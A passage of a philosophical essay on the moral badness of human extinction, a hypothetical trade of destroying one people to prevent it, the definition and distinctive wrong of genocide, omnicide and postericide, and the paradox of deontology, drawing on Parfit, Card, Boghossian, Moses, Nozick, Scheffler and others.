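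Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a version of the equivalence view that is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are bad. She starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In 2017 she considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent many people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilization.
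- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. People who will never exist cannot reject a principle, and people have grounds to object to the end of civilization only if it affects them. Torres quotes her conclusion that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests".

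For contractualists, it matters whether childlessness is involuntary. A government that secretly sterilised its citizens would wrong every person who wanted a child, even if it hurt nobody physically. A couple who want children but can't have them because their water supply is polluted also have a complaint. Contractualists must therefore condemn most ways humanity might end without killing, and can allow only childlessness that the living accept.

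Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, imagined a case that tests whether this is enough. A pill makes everyone who takes it as well off as possible but infertile, and everyone takes it. In Roberts's version, each living person's well-being rises from 8 to 10, while a great many future people who would have lived at 10 are never born. If everyone takes the pill willingly, nobody has a complaint. McMahan still thinks the outcome is worse than if humanity had continued. Since every living person is better off, he concludes that the explanation for why it is worse must refer to the people who will never exist.

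Reactions to this case are difficult to interpret because, as Roberts points out, it is hard to imagine that people wouldn't mind being the last generation, or that a pill could make up for never holding a baby. A reader who recoils may be imagining sad old people in a world without children, and contractualists can explain that reaction. If she still recoils after setting the sadness aside, she has a reason to accept the further-loss view.

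### The value of future lives

On the simplest version of the further-loss view, extinction is bad because future people would have had good lives. Total utilitarians accept this, since they rank outcomes by total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that there would be 500 trillion more people if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a constant population and lives of 100 years. That is about 60,000 for each person alive today. Writers who imagine humanity spreading through space, such as Bostrom, reach far higher figures.

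On this account it makes little difference how humanity ends. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy but, as Torres recounts, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people who share Parfit's view of nuclear war would hesitate to say that. Kellis and Torres worry that if the population seemed likely to collapse, health workers who accepted the further-loss view might be inclined to keep people from getting contraceptives.

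McMahan, quoted by Roberts, describes a dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most are willing to accept. The large number of lives that extinction would prevent seems to resolve the dilemma. Suppose a missed happy life matters only a thousandth as much as an early death. That is probably too little to oblige anyone to have a third child, but 500 trillion missed lives would still matter as much as 500 billion deaths, about 60 times the present population. This reply works only if such small reasons add up across people, and Roberts denies that they do.

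Adding up well-being also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would have more total well-being than 10 billion people with excellent lives, so it would be better. Parfit searched for a theory that would avoid this conclusion, and called it Theory X. He never found it, so he held his view about extinction without a theory that explained it.

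One view Parfit considered limits how much value extra people can add within any one period. For example, if the first life adds 1, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Adding more people to a century then can't make up for making everyone worse off, but an empty century falls far below the limit, and extinction would leave every later century empty. So someone who held this view could think extinction terrible without wanting the largest possible population. Parfit rejected it because it sets no similar limit on how bad suffering can be, which leads to absurd conclusions of its own.

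### Frick and the value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains that Frick compares humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Someone who values a coral reef wants it to survive but need not want as many reefs as possible. Likewise, someone who values humanity has a reason to want it to continue, but no reason to want the largest possible population. This account explains why Glover's pill might be bad without implying that couples should have more children than they want.

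It is less clear what has this value. Finneron-Burns observes that people who talk about humanity in this way seem to mean something like a corporate entity, independent of its members, rather than all living humans. She notes that Frick leaves open what this entity's survival would consist in.

Fanciullo raises a different objection to any view that adds a further value to the welfare of future people. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard hold another such view, that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for future generations. Fanciullo compares several possible futures with a peaceful extinction around the year 2200. If everyone born from now on would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, extinction would be better. Frick can accept this, because he thinks the reason to preserve humanity gives way when people's lives would be very bad. If every future life would be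 just worth living, survival would presumably be better. Survival must become better than extinction at some point between these two futures, and Fanciullo asks where that point is.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, each with a life worth either +1 or −1. If 500 lives are good and 500 are bad, their total welfare is zero, and humanity's final value makes survival better than extinction. Now make one of the good lives bad, so that the total is −2. If survival is no longer better, humanity's final value is worth no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one, and Frick surely meant it to be worth more than that. If survival is still better, some larger number of bad lives must outweigh humanity's value, but any exact threshold, such as 550 rather than 560, seems arbitrary.

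Defenders might reply that the two values are too different to compare precisely, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo answers that they would still have to say at which number the comparison stops being imprecise and extinction becomes better. He concludes that it is preferable to count only the welfare of future lives.

This objection seems to prove too much, because anyone who cares about two things faces a similar series of cases. A woman who values both honesty and kindness can't say exactly how hurtful the truth about a friend's singing must be before she should lie, but this doesn't show that she values only one of them. The missing number is a more serious problem for someone facing the trade, who needs at least a rough idea of how many deaths humanity's final value could outweigh. Frick's account does not supply one.

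### The view that extinction would be better

People who think extinction would be an improvement usually point to human suffering or to the damage people do to the environment. Even a good future would include many people who suffer terribly, and it is not obvious that other people's happiness makes up for this. The philosopher David Benatar adds that in an empty world there would be nobody to miss life's pleasures. Most people who hold this view oppose killing, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children.

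Kellis and Torres list the verdict that the catastrophe in world B, where nobody survives, is better than the one in world A, where a billion people do. That is hard to believe, particularly if the survivors are glad to be alive and have happy children. Someone who holds this view can say that killing the survivors would be wrong, but not that their survival makes the outcome better.

### Four outcomes in numbers

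The table compares four outcomes: the killing of 10 million people, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, a war that kills everyone, and a peaceful extinction in which everyone chooses to have no children. The figures are in billions of early deaths, or of other losses that matter as much.

| View | 10 million killed | 99% killed | Everyone killed | Childless end | Order, least bad first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
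| Equivalence view | 0.01 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 0 | childless end, 10 million, 99%, everyone |
| Further loss: future lives | 0.01 | 8.2 | 500,008.3 | 500,000 | 10 million, 99%, childless end, everyone |
| Further loss: humanity's final value | 0.01 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 5 | 10 million, childless end, 99%, everyone |
| Extinction would be better | 0.01 | 8.2 | 3.3 | −5 | childless end, 10 million, everyone, 99% |

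The second row uses Sagan's 500 trillion lives and counts each missed life as one early death. It also assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover at once. A slow recovery would not change the order, because even if the world stayed almost empty for a thousand years, about 50 billion fewer people would be born, a ten-thousandth of Sagan's total.

The figure of 5 billion in the last two rows is invented, because neither view comes with a number. A higher figure for humanity's final value could make extinction through childlessness worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a very low one could make it less bad than 10 million killings. If the benefit of an empty world outweighed 8.3 billion deaths, killing everyone would be a better outcome than peace.

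Finneron-Burns's contractualism has no row because it does not add up losses. Scanlon's theory compares individuals' complaints one at a time. But counting the people who would have a complaint gives the same result as in the first row.

For each person killed, accepting the trade prevents a loss equal to 829 early deaths on the equivalence view and 1,329 if humanity has the final value assumed here. The figure is still 329 on the view that extinction would be better, and it is about 50 million if every future life counts in full. So someone can think that being extinct is no loss and still see a strong case for accepting. She should also see a nearly equally strong case for destroying a people to prevent the 99 per cent war, because on her view extinction is worse than that war only in that it kills slightly more people.

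The views give different answers when nobody is about to be killed. Suppose that humanity is dying out peacefully because nobody wants children, and that destroying a people of 10 million would somehow change everyone else's mind. On the equivalence view, the killings would prevent no loss. With the invented figure for humanity's final value, each killing would prevent a loss equal to 500 deaths. If future lives count in full, the figure is again about 50 million. A deontologist could accept any of these numbers and still refuse to kill, but the last would make her refusal much harder to defend.

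Roberts gives a reason not to count missed lives and early deaths as the same kind of loss. Suppose that someone causes or allows a two-year-old's well-being to fall from 10 to zero. Roberts thinks he could not make up for this by bringing twenty happy children, or any larger number, into existence. If he causes the harm, the example may only show that it is wrong to harm one child for the sake of others. The example is stronger if he merely allows the harm, because most people would leave one child unrescued to rescue twenty others, but hardly anyone would do so to conceive twenty others. If missed lives can never outweigh the losses of people who exist, the figure in the trade drops from 50 million back to 829.

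## What sets genocide apart, and what a ban on it leaves out

The trade would not only cause 10 million early deaths but also wipe out a whole people. Suppose instead that someone could stop the disaster only by killing 10 million people chosen by lottery from the whole world. About one person in 830 would die, so a people of 10 million would lose about 12,000 members, and every people would survive. If the lottery is easier to accept than the trade, something besides the number of deaths must make genocide wrong.

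### The 1948 definition

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists five acts that count as genocide when someone does them with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part" and "as such":

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
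- imposing measures meant to prevent births within it
- forcibly moving its children to another group.

The treaty applies in peacetime as well as in war, and to private individuals as well as rulers.

Whether an act is genocide depends more on intent than on success. A genocide can leave survivors, whereas an attack that kills nobody is at most attempted homicide. The American philosopher Claudia Card (2003) observes in *Genocide and Social Death* that people survived even the Holocaust, the standard example of genocide.

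Some scholars call the acts that involve no killing "ethnocide" and keep the word "genocide" for mass death. Lemkin, who coined "genocide", thought these acts were both ethnocide and genocide.

Including such acts creates a problem for an absolutist who takes her rule from the law. In a version of the trade where nobody has to die, someone can stop the disaster only by taking all the children of a people of 10 million and raising them among other peoples, until nobody speaks the language or remembers the customs. This is genocide under the Convention, so she must refuse, and everyone dies, including the families she would have separated. Few people would agree with her, even though the act is terrible. She therefore has good reason to limit her ban to destroying a people by killing its members.

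### A people or the same number of strangers

Lemkin thought the whole world lost something when a nation was destroyed. He wrote that the Poles had given the world Copernicus, Chopin and Curie, and that the Greeks had given it Plato and Socrates. This explains why the lottery might be better than the trade. A lottery could kill the next Chopin, but Poland would survive and could produce other composers.

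But some peoples have no Chopin, or none that outsiders have heard of, and destroying them can hardly be less wrong. Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, avoided this problem by valuing variety itself, calling genocide "an attack upon human diversity as such". In *Group Rights, Group Intentions, and the Value of Groups*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2018) treats the appeal to cultural contributions and the appeal to diversity as the two leading accounts of why a crime against one people concerns everyone else. He thinks any defence of genocide's status as a special crime has to explain that concern, and quotes a Polish peasant whose fields lay next to a death camp. Asked what he felt when human ash fell on his land, the man said that when he cut his own finger he felt it, and when someone else cut theirs, they felt it.

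Berel Lang, another American philosopher, argued in 2016 that genocide is the murder of a group as well as of its members. He also saw it as an attack on each victim's autonomy, because victims are killed for reasons unrelated to anything they did or chose. Only the first point separates genocide from the lottery, whose victims also did nothing to deserve a bad number. But that point requires some account of what a group has to lose.

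Lang holds that a group has a right to exist in the future. Luban doubts that this explains anything. The pagan religions of Greece and Rome died out mainly because they lost their worshippers, and nobody had a duty to go on worshipping Zeus. He also thinks Irish voters have no duty to pay for Gaelic schools. If a group's right to exist obliges nobody to stay in it or support it, then it is only a right not to be destroyed or persecuted, and saying that genocide violates this right comes close to saying that genocide is genocide. Luban prefers to ask what groups are worth to their members and to other people.

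Card looks for the harm of genocide in its individual victims. She borrows the term "social death" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who used it for what slavery does to people. Genocide destroys the relationships, including those with earlier and later generations, that give a person an identity and much of the meaning of her life. Someone whose family and village are gone may remember all their customs but have nobody to practise them with. Laws against torture or starvation don't cover this harm, because a person who belonged to no group could still be tortured or starved.

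The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from their traditions the way American slavery cut off Africans, because the central tenets of Judaism survived. Card replied that a tradition can survive while individual victims lose their connection to it. Some hidden children grew up as Christians and learned only later, if ever, that they had been born Jewish. Larry May, a philosopher of international law, gives a similar account in which genocide's distinctive harm is the loss of identity and status that individuals suffer when their group is destroyed.

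These accounts fit a partial genocide better than a complete one. If all 10 million die at the same instant, no one survives to suffer social death. Card discusses a similar case, in which Nazi killing squads slaughtered whole villages on the Eastern Front without warning. She thinks the squads robbed those victims of the chance to mourn and of control over their vital interests, some of which can outlast a person's life. A woman who hopes her grandchildren will sing her songs has lost something if there will be no grandchildren and no songs, even if she never finds out.

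Card says only that the harm of genocide is distinct, and that people shouldn't assume it is no worse than other harms. If it is worse, anyone who could save humanity by either the lottery or the trade should choose the lottery. But that gives her no reason to refuse the trade when the alternative is extinction, which would end every language and tradition, including those of the 10 million. Refusal would bring about for all peoples whatever Lemkin, Arendt or Card would mourn in the loss of one, so the value of peoples counts in favour of accepting. A person who refuses has to say that she must not destroy a people herself, whatever that would prevent.

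### Which groups, and how large a part

Paul Boghossian came to the subject of *The Concept of Genocide* through his Armenian family history. He thinks the Convention's definition plainly fits what the Ottoman Empire did to the Armenians in 1915, but he calls that verdict hollow because he considers the definition deeply flawed.

Boghossian begins with the choice of groups. Stalin killed millions of kulaks, peasants he accused of opposing collective farming, but a class is not a protected group. Some writers defend the list of protected groups because people are born into them and can't leave. Yet people convert to religions, and the list omits gender, which is harder to change. Boghossian also finds it odd to think that killing people for what they were born as is worse than killing them for what they have blamelessly become. But if every group were protected, the list would have to include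 even the faculty of New York University, where he teaches.

Lang answers that the four kinds of group on the list recognisably matter to people, and that states can add others. Luban points out that several already have. Colombia and Ethiopia protect political groups in their own genocide laws, and France protects any group defined by an arbitrary criterion. Card's theory provides a better test than any list. Under it, a group qualifies if it contributes enough to its members' identity that destroying it would cause social death. This would include some political movements but exclude many clubs, and probably the faculty of New York University.

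Boghossian also objects to the words "in part". Taken literally, one person is part of a people, so the Armenian gunmen who assassinated Turkish diplomats in the 1970s and 1980s would have committed genocide against the Turks. Requiring a "substantial" part does not fully solve the problem. A United Nations court ruled that the massacre of 8,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide, but nobody calls the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed 3,000 Americans, genocide. Boghossian doubts that a moral threshold lies between 3,000 and 8,000 deaths, and thinks that setting a percentage would be absurd.

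Luban replies that lawyers have an answer that Boghossian overlooks. Under the United States' genocide statute, the part destroyed must be one whose loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within its nation. Judges reasoned similarly about Srebrenica, where the killers murdered the men and expelled the women, so that no viable Muslim community could remain. The attacks of 2001 fail this test because they did not threaten the survival of the American nation. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how small a community can be. If a hamlet of forty people counts, very small massacres could again be genocides. The trade avoids this problem because it destroys the whole people.

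### Whether genocide is wrong by definition

Boghossian thinks "genocide", like "murder", is meant to name something wrong by definition, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular genocide was justified. But attacking a group isn't always wrong, since the group may have attacked first. The drafters could have added "without moral justification" to the definition, but that would have invited people to ask who decides what is justified. He thinks the words "as such" serve the same purpose less openly, because they restrict genocide to attacks on people just for who they are. Such attacks are never justified, though attacking people for what they have done sometimes is.

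Boghossian then argues that the device fails. If the victims' identity need only be part of the motive, the Allied bombing of Dresden might count as genocide, because the Allies chose the city partly because it was full of Germans. If identity must be the whole motive, hardly anything counts. Even the Ottoman government probably killed Armenians partly because they stood in the way of a Turkish nation-state. Boghossian also describes a dictator who, whenever he wants to impress his subjects, spins a wheel with the names of peoples on it and destroys whichever one comes up. The dictator has nothing against his victims, yet it seems natural to call this genocide.

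The trade also shows that the drafters' device, as Boghossian describes it, overlooks one kind of reason for killing. The person who accepts the trade would kill the 10 million to save everyone else, not because of anything they had done or who they were. If genocide requires hostility to the victims' identity, she does not commit it, and the rule "never commit genocide" does not apply to her. Card describes a more plausible reading, which draws on Lang and the philosopher Hugo Bedau. On this reading, someone intends to destroy a group as such when its destruction is not merely incidental to some further plan. The trade is then genocide, because destroying this people is the means of saving everyone else, and the dictator with the wheel is also guilty of genocide.

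If Boghossian is right about what the word is for, "justified genocide" is a contradiction, like "justified murder". This helps the absolutist less than it seems to. A court can't convict a woman who shot an intruder just because murder is always wrong. It first has to decide whether the shooting was murder. Likewise, if genocide is wrong by definition, the absolutist's premise that no one may commit it is trivial. The other premise, that destroying a particular people would be genocide, already assumes that destroying them would be wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

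Anyone who uses the word in this way should restate the case without it, and ask whether someone may destroy a people of 10 million, killing every member, when nothing else will prevent human extinction. A person can reject the principle "never destroy a people" without misusing a word, and people have rejected it. Luban mentions the passage in the Hebrew Bible where God commands Saul to wipe out the Amalekites and punishes him for failing to finish.

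Card agrees with Bedau that genocide and murder are "in principle, incapable of justification", whereas a homicide can be justified. This is a claim about concepts, so it does not answer the restated question. But Card also describes what makes genocide evil. It characteristically kills defenceless people, including babies, for who they are and not for anything they have done or might do. On her account, a good aim does not excuse it. An evil, as she defines it, combines culpable wrongdoing with reasonably foreseeable, intolerable harm, and a culpable person can do evil while pursuing some other goal.

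This is a strong argument against the genocides that people have committed, whose perpetrators often claimed some higher purpose. It is weaker against the trade. The 8.29 billion people who would live if she accepted are as innocent as the 10 million, and many of them are babies. On Card's account, the person who accepts does evil only if she is culpable, and the two sides disagree about whether she is. To show that she is, Card would need a principle that forbids destroying a people even to save everyone else, and the comparison with murder doesn't provide one.

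### Killing everyone

Suppose a man releases a virus he designed to kill every human being, and doesn't care what groups they belong to. Humanity is not a protected group, because "racial" in the Convention does not refer to the human race. If he commits genocide, it must be against the Danes, the Sikhs and all the other peoples and faiths that will disappear. He knows they will disappear, but does he intend to destroy any of them as such?

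The man with the virus intends to kill everyone, which includes the Danes, but an example from Boghossian suggests that he has formed no intention about Danes. Someone decides to detain the first ten people to leave a plane. All ten turn out to be Irish, and they are the only Irish citizens on board. It would be false to say that he had decided to detain all the Irish passengers, because people form intentions under some descriptions and not others.

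Other accounts of genocidal intent give other answers. The table applies four of them to the trade and to the virus.

| What genocide requires | The trade | The virus |
|---|---|---|
| The perpetrator intends to destroy the group under that description | Yes | No |
| The group's destruction is no accident of a further plan | Yes | Arguably |
| The victims' identity is the whole motive | No | No |
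| The perpetrator foresees the group's destruction | Yes | Yes |

The second answer about the virus is uncertain because nobody can kill everyone and spare the Danes. The man with the virus therefore doesn't destroy the Danes by accident, though destroying them is not a separate part of his plan. The last row gives the view of the psychologist Israel Charny, who counts Stalin's famine as genocide because Stalin foresaw that his grain policies would kill millions, even if he only wanted grain to trade. Card ends her essay with a similar test: a mass murder is genocide if its foreseeable results include the annihilation of a group that matters enough to its members' identity. By that test, the man with the virus commits genocide against every such group.

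On the narrower readings of the law, a man who hates every nation and kills them off one by one until nobody is left would be guilty of genocide, but a man who kills the same people without caring which nations they belong to would not. It is hard to see why this indifference should count in his favour.

He would still be guilty of extermination, a crime against humanity that covers killing anyone as part of a mass killing of civilians, whatever group they belong to. But a successful omnicide would leave no judges, so a useful law has to apply to people who are only preparing or risking one. The case for a separate convention on omnicide is that technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses could give many governments and private groups the power to end humanity on their own. A sceptic could reply that states which have not yet outlawed a nuclear first strike are unlikely to agree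 to such a convention.

A law against omnicide would also not cover anyone who endangered humanity without meaning to. McKinnon designed the crime of postericide partly for such people. She imagines a company that cools a warming planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, while governments are slow to give up fossil fuels. Fifty years later a financial crash ruins the company, the spraying stops, temperatures rise sharply, and civilisation probably collapses. Nobody intended any deaths, but those responsible could be guilty of postericide if they knew of the danger and went ahead without justification.

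McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a drunk driver hit or nearly hit anyone, only that he drove while over the legal alcohol limit. For postericide, the prosecutor would have to show that the accused did the kind of thing that starts or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued. International criminal law has no crimes of endangerment yet, although they are common in national law.

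The crime of postericide does not depend on the further-loss view. McKinnon doubts that international courts would ever have the job of protecting future achievements, so she bases the crime on what near extinction would do to the people who lived through it, who could no longer count on food, health or physical safety. She also has to answer May, who argued in a 2005 book that an attack harms humanity as a whole only if the attackers choose their victims as members of some smaller group. The victims of postericide suffer simply as human beings, so his test would exclude it. McKinnon thinks this is a reason to drop the test, and she seems right, since it would be odd if an attack had to single out part of humanity in order to harm the whole.

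She concedes that the law could backfire. The people most likely to break it are rich and powerful, and they might hide what they were doing, which would make the danger worse.

### Ranking genocide as the worst crime

Lemkin called genocide "the crime of crimes", and United Nations officials often talk as if he was right. In *Genocide as a Category Mistake*, the historian Dirk Moses (2023) argues that this ranking has made other killing of civilians easier, because people are less shocked by killing they don't see as genocide. Because genocide means attacking a group for its identity, a government can answer the charge by saying that it kills for security or victory and that the civilian deaths are a regrettable side effect. Moses's examples include the American bombing of North Korea between 1950 and 1953, which he says killed more than 20 per cent of the population. In *Fit for Purpose?*,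 Moses (2022) adds the famines of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed up to 45 million people and which genocide scholars have left out of their field.

In March 1949, three months after the United Nations approved the Genocide Convention, J. L. Brierly, a professor of international law at Edinburgh, warned that the words "as such" in its definition of genocide would exclude many, and probably most, of the most famous massacres in history. Their perpetrators usually had more mixed motives than the Nazis did. An army could kill a whole enemy population, including the children, without committing genocide, provided it killed them as enemies. Brierly concluded that with the Convention's adoption "nothing important has happened at all".

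Moses thinks hatred and security are much harder to separate as motives than the law implies. His main example is Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the Nazi killing squads and stood trial after the war. Ohlendorf denied acting from racial hatred. When the prosecutor asked why his men had killed Jewish children, he said that they were seeking "permanent security", because the children would grow up to be as dangerous as their parents. He also compared the killings to the Allied bombing of German cities, part of which the philosopher Michael Walzer later defended as an emergency measure. The prosecutors rejected the comparison, and Moses thinks they were right not to accept Ohlendorf's view of the threat. But he thinks they missed the more important point, that states kill civilians of every kind in pursuit of a security they can never achieve.

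Someone who would accept the trade as described should still distrust any official who claims to face it. Ohlendorf, too, said that destroying a people would prevent something terrible, but the threat he described was imaginary.

Moses shows convincingly that the definition leaves out a great deal and that governments take advantage of this. Myanmar and China, for example, describe their treatment of the Rohingya and the Uighurs as security measures. He has less evidence that the ranking causes additional killing. As he recounts, military writers were already arguing in the early 1930s that civilians who supplied an army were as dangerous as its soldiers, more than a decade before Lemkin published the word "genocide". The bombing of North Korea might have been the same without the word.

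One reply to Moses is that other laws already cover much of what the ban on genocide misses. A crime against humanity need not target a protected group or take place during a war, and a government can commit one against its own citizens. In *Examining the Origins of Crimes against Humanity and Genocide*, Paylan and Klonowiecka-Milart (2015) note that a court can convict the same person of both crimes for the same acts, because neither crime fully includes the other. The laws of war also forbid attacks aimed at civilians. If Brierly's army had killed a whole enemy population, its commanders would have no defence under today's law, whatever motive they claimed.

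That coverage is incomplete, though. Crimes against humanity still have no treaty of their own, and states could adopt one as early as 2029, according to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* (2025). ABILA (2026), the American branch of an international lawyers' association, says the four-year process began on 19 January 2026. Even a good treaty would leave the gap that troubles Moses most. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets that also kill civilians, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive.

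The other reply is that a special label is useful. Extermination requires killing, so it can't cover a government that ends a people by taking its children. Lang adds that naming an evil helps people to recognise the good it attacks, in this case the importance of groups. Some of Lemkin's contemporaries feared this emphasis on groups. In 1945 the Austrian writer Leopold Kohr told him that putting groups first repeated the "biological thinking" behind antisemitism. Hersch Lauterpacht, the lawyer responsible for the term "crimes against humanity" in the charter of the Nuremberg trials, worried that focusing on groups would weaken the protection of individuals. Luban considers this the most important objection to the concept of genocide, and says that Lang never answers it.

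These disputes are easier to settle if we separate whether genocide is a distinct crime from whether it is a worse one. A legal system can recognise genocide as a distinct crime without treating it as worse than extermination, and Moses grants that, strictly speaking, lawyers tend to put the two on the same level. Ranking genocide as worse causes more trouble in ethics, for someone whose only absolute rule is "never commit genocide". That rule forbids the trade but allows the lottery, and it also allows a general to kill 10 million civilians to win a war, provided he isn't killing them because of who they are. Most absolutists would rather forbid all intentional killing of innocent people, a rule that forbids the lottery as absolutely as the trade.

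## Why a rule may forbid preventing more of the same wrong

A rule against all intentional killing of innocent people covers the lottery as well as the trade, but it shares a difficulty with the narrower ban on genocide. In a larger version of the case of the tyrant and the fourth people, five governments are each about to destroy a people of 10 million, and someone can stop them only by destroying a sixth people of the same size, which nobody else is threatening. If she refuses, 50 million people die in five genocides, rather than 10 million in one. Absolutists about genocide and absolutists about killing must both say that she should refuse.

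This refusal is in one way easier to defend than refusing the trade, because the sixth people would otherwise survive, but in another way it is harder. The disaster in the trade breaks no moral rule, so someone who refuses the trade can say that genocide is a worse kind of thing than an accident. She can't say that here, because what she would be preventing is also genocide. If genocide is so terrible, why shouldn't she make sure there is as little of it as possible? Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) describes a different paradox, in which two acts are each wrong but doing both is permissible.

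### Two rules that usually agree

Someone who opposes a kind of wrong, W, could follow either of these rules:

- Do not commit W.
- Minimise the number of Ws, whoever commits them.

Suppose that other people will commit n Ws if she commits none, and that by committing one she would prevent k of theirs. The total is n if she commits none and n − k + 1 if she commits one. When k is 0, committing W raises the total, so both rules forbid it. When k is 1, the total stays the same, so the minimising rule permits W. When k is 2 or more, the minimising rule requires her to commit W, which "do not commit W" forbids. With the six peoples, n and k are both 5, so the choice is between five genocides and one.

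The two rules rarely conflict in practice. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the difference between them famous in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines someone who wants the state to protect only those who pay for protection, because taxing some people to protect others would violate the taxpayers' rights. This person seems inconsistent because he cares so much about rights but would leave the rights of the poor unprotected.

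Nozick replies that the objection assumes the man is a "utilitarian of rights", whose goal is for people to violate as few rights as possible. This theory has the same structure as utilitarianism, with that goal in place of maximizing happiness, so someone who held it would tell the sheriff to frame the innocent man. If rights are instead "side constraints" on how people may act, someone can leave some rights unprotected without contradicting himself, though Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

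Nozick then asks, "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" He answers with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may use them for other purposes without their consent. Nozick points out that Kant told people never to treat humanity simply as a means, and did not tell them to minimise how often anyone does so.

This clarifies what a constraint is but does little to justify one. The five governments treat their victims as badly as she would treat the sixth people, and a critic can ask why we shouldn't minimize such treatment. Nozick also hoped to avoid the question of whether constraints hold even in a catastrophe.

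### The charge of irrationality

Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, thinks constraints seem irrational because they conflict with a principle he calls maximizing rationality. On this principle, if someone accepts that a goal is desirable and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. For example, a gardener who wants to lose as few roses as possible will dig up one infected bush to save five. Deontologists agree that genocide is objectionable, yet they tell people to act in ways that lead to more of it.

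Some defenders reply that this begs the question, because only a consequentialist thinks that morality is about producing outcomes. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who gave a version of this reply, thought that talk of better and worse outcomes belongs to benevolence, the virtue that aims at other people's good. A rescuer who can save either a few people or many should, out of benevolence, save the many. But justice forbids some acts regardless of what benevolence would recommend, and Foot held that one can't then ask whether the forbidden act would have led to a better state of affairs. A consequentialist who still asks this is using "better state of affairs" in a sense that comes from his own theory.

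Scheffler finds this hard to believe, because many people who aren't consequentialists say they face a dilemma when violating someone's rights would produce better results. He also thinks he can state the puzzle without mentioning states of affairs, by asking how it can be wrong to reduce the number of wrongs. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) objects that a smaller number of wrongs is itself a state of affairs. That seems correct, but it doesn't defend Foot's view. Someone who hears that five peoples will die instead of one understands that this is worse without needing a theory.

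Maximizing rationality doesn't belong only to consequentialists either. An egoist who always pursues his own greatest advantage follows it too. His view isn't paradoxical, because he never claimed that other people's advantage was desirable. A deontologist might be able to say something similar. Neumann (2020), in *Side Constraint Morality*, observes that the Bible generally doesn't tell people to maximise or minimise anything. "Thou shalt not steal" tells each person not to steal, without mentioning reducing the amount of theft. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* takes this view. If constraints give nobody the goal of a world with fewer violations, a person who follows them isn't failing to achieve it.

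Scheffler doubts that deontologists can avoid having the goal of preventing genocide. Suppose a ruler would profit from committing one. To explain why he shouldn't, they need a point of view wider than his own interests, from which it is preferable that nobody commits genocide. If they adopt that point of view, they seem to have the goal of preventing it. They could say that each person also has the goal of not committing genocide herself, and that this goal comes first. But Scheffler thinks the personal goal gets its importance from the general objection to genocide, so it would be odd to pursue it in a way that leads to more genocides.

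Another explanation of why the ruler should refrain is that he owes it to the people he would kill. This duty is different from a duty to help reduce killing in general. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes the ordinary view that if someone can stop two others from violating their victims only by violating another person herself, she still has her obligation to that person. On this account, the sixth people can demand that the ruler not kill them. The other five can demand the same of their own governments, but they can ask the ruler only for help. This weakens Scheffler's argument, because the ruler's reason no longer depends on a preference about the total. But it doesn't explain why five peoples' need for help counts for less than one people's claim not to be killed.

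### Whose wrongs, and when

A constraint can look like a concern with avoiding one's own wrongdoing. Nozick noticed that someone could present it as a goal by giving her own violations infinite weight, though he considered this a gimmick. If avoiding one's own wrongdoing were the point, the right rule would be to minimize the wrongs one commits. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, shows how that rule differs from similar-looking ones.

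In his main example, Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's birthday party at 2 pm and has hailed the last available taxi. Two strangers need it to keep comparable promises at the other end of town, also at 2 pm. If she takes the taxi, they break two promises, whereas if she lets them have it, she breaks only one. Anyone who says she must keep her promise accepts a constraint on promise-breaking, but several rules would require her to keep it.

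Hammerton distinguishes them with two further cases. In both, Sylvia has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César, and she can keep either her promise to César or the other two. In the first case, all three promises are due now. In the second, César's is due now and the other two are due next week. The table compares three of Hammerton's rules with two that count everyone's promises.

| Rule | Taxi | All due now | César's now, the others next week |
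|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | take it | wrong either way | wrong either way |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking, now and later | take it | break César's | break César's |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking at this moment | take it | break César's | keep César's |
| Minimise everyone's promise-breaking at this moment | give it up | break César's | keep César's |
| Minimise everyone's promise-breaking, now and later | give it up | break César's | break César's |

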